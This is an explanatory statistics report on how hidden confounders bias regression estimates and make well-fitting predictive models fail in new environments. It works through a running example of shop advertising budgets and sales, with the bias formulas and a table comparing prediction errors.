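# Hidden confounding in regression: why a good predictive fit can fail in a new environment

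## What a regression estimates and what a hidden confounder is

Regression estimates how the average of one variable, the outcome Y, varies with other variables, the covariates X. Analysts use it to forecast a shop's sales based on its advertising, or a patient's risk of dying based on measurements taken at admission. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both X and Y. A regression with a hidden confounder can still forecast well in the setting where the data were collected, but it can fail in another hospital, market or period, and it can mislead analysts about what changing X would do.

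The rest of this report uses one example. A chain has many shops, and each week the manager of each shop picks an advertising budget X. The shop then takes in sales Y, and head office has records of both.

### The average that goes with each X

From those records an analyst can average the sales of all shop-weeks with a given budget x. With unlimited data, that average is the conditional expectation of Y given X = x, written E[Y | X = x]; the whole function is E[Y | X]. (E in front of square brackets means an average over the population, the ideal case of unlimited data from the same source.)

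The reason to estimate this function is that it has the lowest mean squared error, or MSE, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Let m(X) be any prediction rule whatever. Its error Y − m(X) is the sum of two gaps, Y − E[Y | X] and E[Y | X] − m(X), and the MSE splits along the same line:

E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − m(X))²]

The cross term from squaring the sum is zero because, at any given value of X, the first gap averages to zero and the second is a fixed number. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) gives the algebra line by line. The choice of m doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero when m is the conditional expectation. So no other rule, linear or not, has a lower expected squared error than E[Y | X]. The remaining error is the average variance of Y among cases with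 the same X. According to *Optimal Linear Interpolation under Differential Information* (2026), most machine learning tasks, including training a neural network on squared error, amount to approximating E[Y | X].

In practice, we fit a regression to a finite sample and usually restrict its shape. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, show that the best straight-line predictor of Y is also the best straight-line approximation to E[Y | X]. In their example, a straight line approximates a steep exponential curve poorly, a quadratic does better, and a cubic is very close. In this report, "naive regression" means any fit of Y on the measured covariates, whether a line or a neural network, that does not account for hidden causes.

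All the averages in the proof are over one population, so the conditional expectation is guaranteed to be the best predictor only in that population.

### Seeing X and setting X

Sales depend on more than advertising. Write

Y = f(X) + U

where f is the structural function, the part of Y that X itself produces, and U is the disturbance, everything other than X that affects Y. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work with a model of this form and call f the causal function. By convention U averages zero over the population, so f(x) is the average sales the chain would get if head office set every budget to x. The plus sign is an assumption in its own right: a given change of budget has the same effect in every shop, whatever that shop's U.

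E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over a different group, the shops whose managers chose x. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion*, writes the two quantities as E(Y | observe X = x) and E(Y | set X = x), and much of the literature writes the second as E[Y | do(X = x)]. They are equal if a lottery assigns X. Otherwise they generally differ, and the difference is the average of U among the cases observed at x. Wasserman complains that many textbooks describe a regression coefficient as the change in Y when X changes, although it is only the change in our prediction of Y. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, contrast the performance to expect from an employee who earns a certain salary with the performance to expect if management decides to put someone on that salary.

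This distinction in economics dates to Trygve Haavelmo's work in 1943. According to Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Haavelmo showed that the term ax in a structural equation y = ax + ε need not equal the conditional expectation of Y. He explained the meaning of a by turning from "passive predictions" to "a problem of government planning". In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger still had to defend reading ax as the expected value of Y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that ax could not mean that, because it differed from E(Y | X = x). Pearl thinks both were partly right, since the structural coefficient is not a property of the joint distribution of the data. Records of X and Y alone, however many, therefore cannot determine f without some further assumption.

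Part of the confusion comes from notation. Chen and Pearl examined six popular econometrics textbooks and found that none used separate symbols for the seeing and the setting quantity. One defined the error term as Y − E[Y | X]. That is the residual, the part of Y left over after the best prediction, and it is uncorrelated with X by construction. The disturbance U differs from the residual and may well be correlated with X. An analyst who plots residuals against X and sees no pattern has therefore checked the shape of the fit but learned nothing about U.

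### The hidden confounder

In the chain of shops, local demand makes U and X go together. A manager who expects a busy week spends more on advertising, and a busy week brings in more sales whether or not anyone advertises. Head office keeps no record of local demand. Call it H, and let the two equations be

X = H + V

Y = X + 2H + E

V is everything else that affects the budget, such as a manager's liking for posters. E, when written without brackets, is everything else that affects sales, such as the weather. H, V and E are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y are measured in thousands of euros a week above or below the chain's average, and H is an index of demand on a similar scale.

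In this example f(x) = x and U = 2H + E. The structural slope is 1, so an extra thousand euros of advertising brings in an extra thousand euros of sales, which is a loss once the shop has paid for the goods. The naive regression gives a higher slope, for reasons explained in the next section. The equations come from *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), which adds another measured variable that randomly pushes X up or down. The paper's example of a confounder is an unobserved gene that regulates two other genes whose activity a researcher measures.

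Whether a confounder is hidden depends only on which variables were recorded. Chernozhukov and colleagues collected the prices of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon, using sales rank as a proxy for sales. A plain regression of log sales on log price gave a slope with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.050, suggesting that price hardly mattered to buyers. But a well-known brand or a character from a television show lets the seller charge more and also increases sales. When they adjusted for brand, physical dimensions and product category, the interval moved to between −0.10 and −0.029. With more flexible methods, and a language model to turn the product descriptions into usable covariates, it moved to between −0.21 and −0.13. The methods changed along with the data, so the shift can't be attributed entirely to the extra covariates, and nobody knows the true elasticity. Still, the estimates moved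 in the direction one would expect if each round of adjustment removed some confounding.

To count as a confounder, H must also influence X, rather than be influenced by it. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) discusses smoking in pregnancy. Women who smoke differ from those who do not in diet, alcohol use and access to prenatal care. These affect infant mortality, so they are confounders. Birthweight is also associated with both smoking and mortality, but it is not a confounder, because smoking lowers it. Adjusting for birthweight creates a bias. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked have lower mortality than those whose mothers did not. An algorithm that selects confounders only by the strength of their association with X and Y can therefore pick the wrong variables.

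### Environments, the confounder link and the confounder effect

An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of X, Y and H. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) lists sites, time periods, experimental conditions and policy regimes as examples. Data from one environment are useful in another only if something stays the same between them. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) assumes a single causal model for all environments and lets only the distributions of the model's outside inputs vary. Schur and colleagues hold less fixed, requiring the average effect of X on Y to be the same everywhere, apart from a constant, but allowing the influence of H on Y to differ.

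The confounder link in an environment is the dependence between H and X. In the chain of shops, the link exists because managers spend more when they expect high demand. If head office instead sets every shop's budget by lottery, the link disappears. If it gives larger budgets to shops in areas with weak demand, the link reverses. The link can also weaken while managers respond to demand as before. If their whims, V, vary more, H still enters the budget with a coefficient of 1, but a high budget is weaker evidence of high demand.

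The confounder effect is how strongly H acts on Y, which is the coefficient 2 in the second equation. If a rival opened next door to every shop in a region and took half of the extra business that a busy week brings, the coefficient there would drop to 1. The link would stay the same because managers would still budget exactly as before.

Researchers have studied both kinds of change. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) puts the hidden causes in the error term, keeps the structural slope fixed, and lets the distribution of the covariates differ between training and test data. Christiansen and colleagues point out that when somebody intervenes on X, the distribution of Y given both X and H stays the same, but the distribution of Y given X alone may change. An analyst who cannot see H can work only with the distribution given X alone. In their illustrative model, Schur and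 colleagues vary the confounder effect across environments and keep the joint distribution of H and X fixed. The covariates then have the same distribution in every environment, so comparing budgets across regions would not reveal the change. Later sections vary the link and the effect separately, because they damage a regression in different ways and call for different remedies.

### Problems that resemble confounding

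A larger sample reduces sampling noise, the error that comes from having a finite number of cases, but it does not reduce confounding. The first toy-car interval, −0.008 to 0.050, was already narrow, and it does not overlap with the last one. More toy cars would have narrowed the first interval further, but the slope would still have mixed the effect of price with the appeal of the brand.

Overfitting occurs when a flexible model fits chance patterns in its particular sample. The standard check is to hold back part of the data, fit on the rest, and measure the MSE on the part held back. An overfitted model does badly on this check, but a confounded model can do as well as possible, because the held-back cases come from the same environment and E[Y | X] is the best predictor there. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the problem they address as a different type of overfitting that can affect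 even the population version of a regression, because the fit is too closely adapted to one distribution rather than to one sample. Simplifying the model or adding data from the same source does not remove this problem. A more flexible model would help if a straight line had been fitted to a curved relationship, but here it only brings the fit closer to the same conditional expectation.

Some hidden causes of Y are unrelated to X, such as the weather in the shop example. Weather makes sales harder to predict, which raises the lowest MSE achievable with X alone. But sunny weeks are no more common at high budgets than at low ones, so average sales at each budget still follow f. Local demand wouldn't bias the slope either if managers set budgets without regard to it, even though it would affect sales as much as before. Any outcome worth predicting has many unmeasured causes, but only those that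 also affect X are confounders.

### What the user wants to know

How much this matters depends on what the regression is for. Hernán and colleagues distinguish prediction, which uses some observed features of the world to estimate others, from counterfactual prediction, which estimates what would have happened if the world had been different. Among patients with heart failure, an earlier hospital stay may help predict death, but that doesn't mean turning patients away would save lives. *Regression and Causality* (2020) applies the same distinction to coefficients, which may still be useful for prediction outside a causal framework but are not guaranteed to explain anything. When there is a hidden confounder, we also need to distinguish prediction in the same environment from prediction in a new one, because a regression that forecasts well in the first may forecast badly in the second. Someone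 at the chain might therefore use the same records to try to answer three different questions.

A stock planner sees the budget X that a manager has chosen and wants to know what sales Y to expect in that shop this week, given X.

The chain buys shops in another country, where managers set their budgets differently, and the planner wants to keep using the old fit. What Y should the planner expect there?

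And the finance director is considering whether to raise every budget by a thousand euros. What would Y become if X were changed?

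## Calculating the bias from a hidden confounder

Start from Y = f(X) + U and average both sides over the cases with X = x. Among those cases f(X) is the fixed number f(x), so

E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[U | X = x]

The last term is the bias. In the shop example, it is how far above or below normal sales would have been anyway in shops with budget x, mostly because of local demand. The derivation assumes only that U is added to f(X), so the structural function f can have any shape and there can be any number of hidden causes.

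### The omitted-variable formula

Now let f be a straight line with slope β, and let each unit of H add γ to Y, so that Y = βX + γH + E. The best straight line through X and Y has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two variables move together. Substituting for Y, and remembering that E is unrelated to X, gives

fitted slope = β + γ × Cov(X, H)/Var(X)

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. Its ratio is the slope from a regression of H on X, which is how much higher H is, on average, where X is one unit higher.

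In the running example X = H + V, so Cov(X, H) = Var(H) = 1 and Var(X) = 1 + 1 = 2. A shop that spends a thousand euros more than average has, on average, demand half a unit above normal. Each unit of demand brings in two thousand euros. The fitted slope is therefore

1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2

which is twice the structural slope. A finance director who took it for the return on advertising would expect an extra two thousand euros of sales from an extra thousand of budget, and would get one thousand.

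Only part of the confounder's influence changes the slope. In *Penalized mixed models to adjust for batch effects and unobserved confounding*, Lu and Breheny (2025) split this influence into a part that varies with the covariates and a remainder uncorrelated with them. Here 2H = X + (H − V). The X term raises the slope from 1 to 2, and H − V looks like ordinary noise.

### Which way the bias points

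An analyst can often predict the direction of the bias without measuring H. Var(X) is always positive, so the bias is positive if H moves X and Y in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. Demand raises both budgets and sales, so the naive slope is too high. If head office gave larger budgets to shops with weak demand, so that X = −H + V, the naive slope would be 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, and advertising would appear to have no effect on sales.

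A positive bias can make a negative effect look smaller than it is. *The financial protection effect of Ghana National Health Insurance Scheme* applies the rule to the effect of insurance on households' out-of-pocket spending on care. People in poor health are more likely to insure themselves and also spend more, so the bias is positive. Low wealth goes with less insurance and less spending, and the product of these two negative associations is also a positive bias. Insurance is expected to reduce spending, so the positive bias makes the saving look smaller than it is.

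The same pattern of signs appears in logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. In *The Sign of the Bias of Unmeasured Confounding*, VanderWeele (2008) proves that, for less restricted models, the sign of the bias can be determined if the confounder's relationships with the treatment and the outcome are both monotone, meaning they never change direction.

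### When the bias is zero

The linear formula gives a bias of zero if H has no effect on Y or if H, like the weather, is uncorrelated with X. Biases from two hidden confounders can also cancel, but an analyst who has measured neither has no reason to expect this.

A hidden variable can even determine X completely and leave the slope unbiased. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example X = H² and Y = θX + H, with H normally distributed. For instance, managers might advertise heavily in both very busy and very quiet weeks. At any given budget the busy and quiet weeks balance, so E[H | X = x] = 0 and the regression recovers θ.

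Their general formula shows where that case fits. For a coefficient on X, with or without measured controls, the size of the bias is

|ρ| × √R²_Y × √(R²_X / (1 − R²_X)) × S

R²_X is the share of the variance in X, after allowing for the controls, that the hidden variable H explains. R²_Y is the share that H explains of the variance in Y left over by the naive fit. S is the standard deviation of that leftover part of Y divided by the standard deviation of the part of X left over after allowing for the controls, and an analyst can estimate it from the data. ρ is the correlation between the error that omitting H causes in predicting Y and the error it causes in predicting X. In the running example the four factors are 1, √(2/3), 1 and √(3/2), and their product is 1, the same bias as before. In the example with X = H², ρ is zero. An analyst who can only guess how strong H might be can still use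 the formula to put bounds on the bias.

### More data and more flexible models

In the running example, a typical 95% confidence interval for the naive slope runs from about 1.76 to 2.24 with 100 shop-weeks, and from about 1.98 to 2.02 with 10,000. The interval narrows around β plus the bias, and the structural slope of 1 is outside it in both cases.

A flexible model can make the misunderstanding worse. Suppose demand has only two levels, busy (H = 1) and quiet (H = −1), equally likely, and V is normal. The means and variances are the same as before, so the best straight line still has slope 2. The conditional expectation, however, is now a curve:

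E[Y | X = x] = x + 2 tanh(x)

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, because a very low budget almost guarantees a quiet week and a very high one a busy week. A neural network with enough data would learn the resulting regression curve, and its predictions would be better than the straight line's. The curve's slope is 3 at the average budget and falls towards 1 at the extremes. An analyst might well interpret this as diminishing returns to advertising, but the structural function is a straight line and all of the curvature comes from demand.

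*Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026) separates these two sources of error. Better learning methods can close the gap between the estimate and the quantity that the observed data define, but not the gap between that quantity and the causal one. Closing the first gap can increase the total error. Suppose an analyst in the running example uses a penalised regression, which deliberately shrinks slopes towards zero, and gets 1.8. Removing the shrinkage would move the estimate to 2, further from the structural slope. Lu and Breheny had to guard against this effect in their simulations. If confounding had always pushed coefficients away from zero, it would have offset the shrinkage of the LASSO, a popular penalised method, and made that method look better than it is.

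Flexible models help to use the measured covariates fully. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) makes this point with experimental and observational data on a company's new product feature. But for the outcome the feature targeted, many different estimates from the observational sample shared a systematic bias, which the paper attributes to one or more missing confounders. The preferred outcome model had an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases) of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard device and user characteristics contained little information about that outcome, so a better algorithm could not have improved the predictions much.

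### Several covariates

With several covariates, each coefficient in the naive regression of Y equals its structural value plus γ times that covariate's coefficient in a regression of H on all the covariates together. *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (2022) derives this for a treatment and one control. Both coefficients include part of the confounder's effect, even though the residual averages zero at every combination of treatment and control values.

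Lu and Breheny give the bias for any number of covariates and confounders as

τ = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XHᵀ] γ

where X and H are now lists of variables and τ is the list of biases, one per covariate. E[XHᵀ] records which covariates go with which confounders. The inverse of E[XXᵀ] brings in the correlations among the covariates, and through them the bias spreads to covariates that are unrelated to H.

Suppose head office also hands out advertising vouchers by lottery. Let A be the value of a shop's voucher, in thousands of euros above or below average, with variance 1, so that

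X = A + H + V

The vouchers have no connection with demand and affect sales only by raising the budget. A regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 5/3. If the analyst adds A as a control, the best guess of demand becomes (X − A)/2, and the regression finds

E[Y | X, A] = X + 2 × (X − A)/2 = 2X − A

Each thousand euros of vouchers appears to reduce a shop's sales by a thousand euros, though the true coefficient is zero. The estimate is negative because a shop with a large voucher and an ordinary total budget must have had a manager who added little, usually in response to weak demand. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) warns against reading the coefficients of controls as effects, a common mistake in published tables of results known as the "table 2 fallacy".

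### Controls that add bias

Adding the vouchers also raised the coefficient on advertising from 5/3 to 2, so its bias grew from 2/3 to 1. Pearl (2012) explains why in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*. Without the control, some of the differences in budget between shops come from the lottery, and those differences don't bias the estimate. Holding A fixed removes them, so demand accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. In a linear model, the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between A and X. Here r² = 1/3, so the factor is 3/2.

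A is an instrument, a measured variable that moves X, is independent of U and affects Y only through X. It has other uses, but it is a bad control. An analyst would not learn this from ordinary checks because, as Pearl notes, an instrument looks like a confounder: it comes before X, correlates with both X and Y, and still correlates with Y at a given X. He cites a 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that advised researchers to include variables that predict treatment, whether or not they predict the outcome. Pearl instead recommends ranking candidate controls by their importance for the outcome, because the best predictors of X can amplify the bias most.

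The result is less general outside linear models. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) proves it for a wide class of models with monotone relationships and constructs exceptions. According to *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, group fixed effects can also amplify bias, even though they are not obvious instruments. In the shop example, fixed effects would give each shop its own baseline, which removes every stable difference between shops. If those differences came mostly from habits unrelated to demand, and week-to-week changes in budget mostly followed demand, the bias would grow.

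Even controlling for a genuine confounder can do harm while another remains hidden. Let the vouchers also affect sales directly, adding d for each unit:

Y = X + 2H + dA + E

A now influences both X and Y. Without A in the regression the bias is (2 + d)/3, and with A it is 1, whatever d is. So controlling for A reduces the size of the bias only if d is above 1 or below −5. If d = −2, say because vouchers come with a compulsory price cut, the two biases cancel when the analyst leaves A out, and adding A creates a bias of 1. Clarke (2009), in *Return of the Phantom Menace*, shows that extra controls may increase or decrease omitted-variable bias, and that researchers cannot know for certain which has happened. He objects to the habit of adding many controls in the hope of reducing that bias.

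Controlling for the right variable can remove the bias. If head office recorded demand and added it to the regression, the slope on X would be exactly 1. If managers responded to demand only by basing their budgets on a written sales forecast, controlling for the forecast would also remove the bias, even with demand hidden, because the remaining differences in budget would be unrelated to demand. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses causal diagrams to distinguish good controls from bad ones. The bad controls, all of which may improve the predictions, include variables on the path from X to Y, such as the number of customers the advertising draws in, and consequences of Y, such as a manager's sales bonus. They also include some colliders, variables with two or more causes, because holding a collider fixed makes its causes correlated.

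### Measures of fit do not reveal the bias

R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variance in Y that the predictions explain. In the running example, Y is 3H + V + E, so its variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The naive line predicts 2X, and its error, H − V + E, has variance 3, so it explains 8/11 of the variance, or 73%. The structural line predicts X, and its error, 2H + E, has variance 5, so it explains 6/11, or 55%.

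An analyst who chose between the two lines by R² would pick the biased one, even on held-back data from the same shops. The naive line predicts better because a high budget is a sign of high demand, and the structural line leaves out this association. The difference between the two mean squared errors, 5 − 3 = 2, equals the average squared bias, but calculating this difference requires already knowing the structural line.

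The voucher example is similar. Adding A raised R² from 69% to 75% while it pushed the slope on advertising further from the truth.

No other statistic calculated from X and Y alone would necessarily do better. Suppose H, V and E are all normal, and consider three ways in which sales might arise:

Y = X + 2H + E

Y = 2X + E′

Y = 3X − 2H + E

The first system is the running example. The second has no confounding, and E′ is independent noise with variance 3. In the third, H might be competition from rivals, which reduces sales and makes managers advertise more. In all three, X has variance 2, Y has variance 11 and their covariance is 4. For normal variables with mean zero, those three numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so the systems would produce the same regression line, R² and residual plots, even with unlimited data. But raising every budget by a thousand euros would bring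 in one thousand euros of sales in the first system, two thousand in the second and three thousand in the third. Christiansen and colleagues cite the linear normal model with a single covariate as a case where the observed distribution does not determine f, and add that it does in some linear models with non-normal variables.

Omitting a confounder can also reduce the fit too little to attract attention. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 people. Wages depend on work experience, a parent's wage, ability and a college degree. The true coefficients are 2.0 on the degree and 5.0 on ability, and people with more ability are more likely to have a degree. A linear regression with all four variables recovers the coefficients and has an R² of 0.975 on held-out data. Leaving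 out ability lowers R² only to 0.968, but the estimated coefficient on the degree is then too high.

The omitted-variable formula gives the approximate size of the error. Under the simulation's settings, graduates have about 0.19 more ability than comparable non-graduates. Multiplying this by the coefficient on ability, 5.0, gives a bias of nearly 1, so the regression estimates that a degree adds about 3 an hour to wages instead of 2. R² barely changes because most of the variation in wages comes from the parent's wage, which both regressions include.

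Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) simulates a drug that lowers blood pressure and compares regressions with different sets of covariates. The regression recovers the fall in pressure when it includes the right control, but with the dose alone, confounding makes the drug appear to raise blood pressure. The regression with the highest R² also includes an instrument and a collider, and it too has the wrong sign. When this regression is built into a model of the circulation, the model predicts that increasing the dose will raise the patient's blood pressure.

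## How a biased fit that predicts well fails in a new environment

In the chain's home market, the naive line, 2X, predicts sales better than the structural line, X, because a high budget is a sign of high demand. The planner now wants to use the naive line for the shops the chain has bought abroad. It will predict well there only if a high budget is as strong a sign of high demand as it is at home and demand affects sales as much.

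### The bias in each environment

Write E_e for an average within environment e. Averaging Y = f(X) + U over the cases in e with the same X gives

E_e[Y | X] = f(X) + E_e[U | X]

This is the formula from the previous section, applied to one environment at a time. The structural function f has no label e because we assume that an extra thousand euros of advertising brings in the same extra sales in every environment. The bias can differ between environments, so we write it as b_e(x) = E_e[U | X = x]. The bias in the training environment is b_0(x), and in the running example b_0(x) = x.

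In the home environment, the bias b_0 is the best guess of the disturbance U from the budget alone, and it lowers the MSE from 5 to 3. But a naive fit learns f + b_0 as a single function, so an analyst who applies the fit in a new environment also applies the home bias there.

The split of the MSE from the first section holds within any environment, and it shows what this costs. Let N_e be the lowest MSE that any prediction from X can reach in e. Then

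MSE of the naive fit = N_e + E_e[(b_e(X) − b_0(X))²]

MSE of the structural function = N_e + E_e[b_e(X)²]

The naive fit's extra error depends on how much the bias has changed since training, while the structural function's depends only on how large the bias is now. If the confounding hasn't changed, the naive fit is still the best predictor, however biased it is.

With one confounder in a linear system, the bias b_e(x) is the confounder effect times E_e[H | X = x], so a change in either can alter it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, consider a change in how H influences X. The distribution of Y given X is an average of the distributions of Y given X and each value of H, weighted by the probability of that value given X. In their setting, the weights change but the distribution of Y given both X and H stays fixed. A fit may therefore fail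 in a new environment even if the overall distribution of H and its effect on Y are unchanged. Their example is a model that learns to treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of a favourable review and is then applied to mostly unfavourable Amazon reviews. In the illustrative model of Schur and colleagues, the weights stay fixed and the confounder effect changes, which also alters the bias.

*Feature salience* (2026) gives an example in which a photographer mostly takes pictures of dogs and watermarks every picture, so an image classifier learns to associate the watermark with dogs. The classifier did worse when the test set contained none of the photographer's pictures, and when the photographer began taking as many pictures of cats as of dogs. According to the paper, redesigning the watermark should cause a similar loss. The paper also says that learning such an association is not a problem in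 itself. This agrees with the formula for the naive fit's MSE, which implies that the association does harm only when it changes.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning researchers usually describe a new environment by how the joint distribution of X and Y changes, without mentioning H. In covariate shift, the distribution of X changes while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. In concept shift, the distribution of Y given X changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) divides distribution shift into these two parts, as earlier work did.

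Covariate shift alone is the milder problem because E[Y | X] remains the best predictor, but a fit with the wrong shape can still predict badly. In the previous section's example where demand was either busy or quiet, the regression curve had a slope of 3 near the average budget and close to 1 at the extremes. A straight line fitted to shops with widely varying budgets would be too flat for a country where every shop spends close to the average. A standard remedy is to reweight the training cases so that their budgets are distributed like those in the new environment.

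The new shops may also have budgets that no shop at home ever had. Chen and Xia point out that concept shift, as usually defined, has no definite value at those budgets, because the training data contain no distribution of Y to compare with the new one. Their own measure pairs each new value of X with nearby training values and compares the distributions of Y at the paired values.

Hidden confounding can produce covariate shift and concept shift together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares different causal positions for a hidden variable whose distribution changes between environments. If the variable affects X, and affects Y only through X, then only the distribution of X changes, which is covariate shift. If it affects both X and Y directly, the distribution of Y given X can change too, which is concept shift. In both cases, the joint distribution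 of X and Y at any given value of the hidden variable stays the same across environments, but an analyst who has not recorded that variable cannot use this fact.

Suppose demand abroad is higher on average, with mean m instead of 0, and everything else is as it was at home. Managers still budget by X = H + V, so the average budget also rises by m. That is the covariate shift. A shop with budget x is now x − m above the local average, and half of that gap, on average, comes from demand. Its expected demand is therefore

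m + (x − m)/2 = (x + m)/2

and expected sales are x + 2(x + m)/2, or 2x + m. At home they were 2x. So the same budget now goes with higher sales, which is concept shift, even though managers, customers and advertising all behave exactly as before.

Pooling data from many such regions would not help. A region with one more unit of demand than another has, on average, a budget higher by 1 and sales higher by 3, so comparing regional averages gives a slope of 3. The slope within each region is 2, and the structural slope is 1. The more the regions differ in demand, the closer the pooled slope gets to 3. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which Y rose with X in every environment but the pooled regression line sloped downwards.

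A change in how much demand varies also moves the best slope. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive the best linear predictor for each environment in a linear model with hidden confounding. With one covariate and all means at zero, it has slope

β + γ × Var_e(H)/Var_e(X)

when a unit of H raises X by one unit. If the variance of demand in the running example is s instead of 1, the slope is 1 + 2s/(s + 1), which is 2.6 for s = 4 and 1.4 for s = 1/4. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that reweighting does not cure this. Reweighting changes how much each budget counts in the fit, but the average sales at that budget are still the home average.

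Concept shift can also occur without any covariate shift. For example, if rivals halve the effect of demand on sales, an analyst who monitors only the budgets will notice nothing. Monitoring budgets can also raise false alarms. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), methods that compare only the covariates in training and deployment also react to benign shifts, which do not make the predictions worse. In the chain, the shift would be benign if the variances of demand and of managers' whims both halved. Budgets would vary less, but half of any gap between a budget and the average would still come from demand, so 2X would still be the best predictor, and its MSE would fall from 3 to 2.

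### The errors of two fixed lines

Now fix the two lines as they stood at home, 2X and X, and use them in various new environments. Since Y = X + 2H + E, the structural line's error is always

Y − X = 2H + E

and the naive line's error is

Y − 2X = 2H + E − X

In the original environment, X = H + V, so the naive error is H − V + E. The previous section found that the mean square of the naive error is 3 and that of the structural error is 5.

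Suppose head office abroad gives larger budgets to shops with weak demand, so that X = −H + V. Substituting this into the naive error gives

2H + E − (−H + V) = 3H − V + E

with a mean square of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The structural error does not contain X, so its mean square stays at 5.

If a lottery sets the budgets, with the same variance of 2, then X is independent of H and no longer cancels part of 2H in the naive error, 2H + E − X. The naive line's mean squared error is therefore 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, while the structural line's is still 5.

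Next let average demand rise to m. Write H = m + H′, where H′ has mean 0 and variance 1. The naive error is H − V + E = m + H′ − V + E, with a mean square of m² + 3. The structural error is 2m + 2H′ + E, with a mean square of 4m² + 5. This time the structural line does worse, because higher average demand raises sales by 2m beyond what the budget produces. The naive line captures half of this extra rise because budgets rise too.

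If each unit of demand adds d to sales instead of 2, the naive error is (d − 1)H − V + E and the structural error is dH + E.

The table gives these results, along with a case in which head office adds c to every manager's chosen budget. The bias and the lowest possible MSE are for normally distributed H, V and E, but the errors of the two lines depend only on means and variances.

| Environment | Bias at budget x | Lowest possible MSE | MSE of naive line 2X | MSE of structural line X |
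|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | x | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Link reversed, X = −H + V | −x | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| X randomised, variance 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| X shifted by c | x − c | 3 | c² + 3 | 5 |
| Confounder effect d instead of 2 | dx/2 | d²/2 + 1 | (d − 1)² + 2 | d² + 1 |
| the same, with d = −2 | −x | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| the same, with d = 4 | 2x | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Mean of H moved to m | x + m | 3 | m² + 3 | 4m² + 5 |
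| the same, with m = 2 | x + 2 | 3 | 7 | 21 |

The naive line does worst, relative to the structural line, where the confounding reverses. Its MSE there is 11, but sales have a variance of only 3, so the planner would do much better to ignore the budgets and predict average sales for every shop. When budgets are randomised, sales have a variance of 7, and predicting the average does just as well as the naive line.

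The structural line has an MSE of 5 in every row where only the budgets change. Christiansen and colleagues distinguish interventions on X that remove the confounding, such as a lottery, from those that preserve it, such as a fixed top-up. The structural line's error is U, and neither kind of intervention changes the distribution of U. The worst-case results in the next section rely on this constant MSE. The structural line can still predict poorly, however. When the link is reversed, its MSE of 5 is also worse than the 3 from predicting the average.

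The structural line predicts worse than the naive line when confounding stays the same or grows. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* reports a simulation in which the causal solution's performance deteriorated rapidly as the hidden confounder contributed more variation to the outcome, while least squares adjusted better. In the running example, raising the variance of demand from 1 to 4 increases the naive line's MSE from 3 to 6 and the structural line's from 5 to 17.

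Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, found a similar trade-off when they simulated an outcome with one measured and one hidden cause. One model used only the measured cause. The other also used a variable that carried information about the hidden cause but had no effect on the outcome. Both models were sensitive to shifts in the hidden cause's mean, but the one with the extra variable had the lower error. Adding enough noise to that variable reversed the ranking.

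A single rule gives the break-even points in the table. Subtracting the structural function's MSE from the naive fit's leaves

E_e[b_0(X)²] − 2E_e[b_0(X) b_e(X)]

which is negative when E_e[b_0(X) b_e(X)]/E_e[b_0(X)²] is above 1/2. Roughly, the naive fit predicts better as long as more than half of the training bias carries over. With a confounder effect of d the ratio is d/2, so the break-even point is d = 1, half the original effect. For budgets shifted by c it is 2/(2 + c²), and the two lines break even at c = √2, about 1.41. That happens to be the standard deviation of budgets at home, and the same holds whenever the bias is a straight line: the structural line predicts better once a fixed shift in X exceeds one standard deviation.

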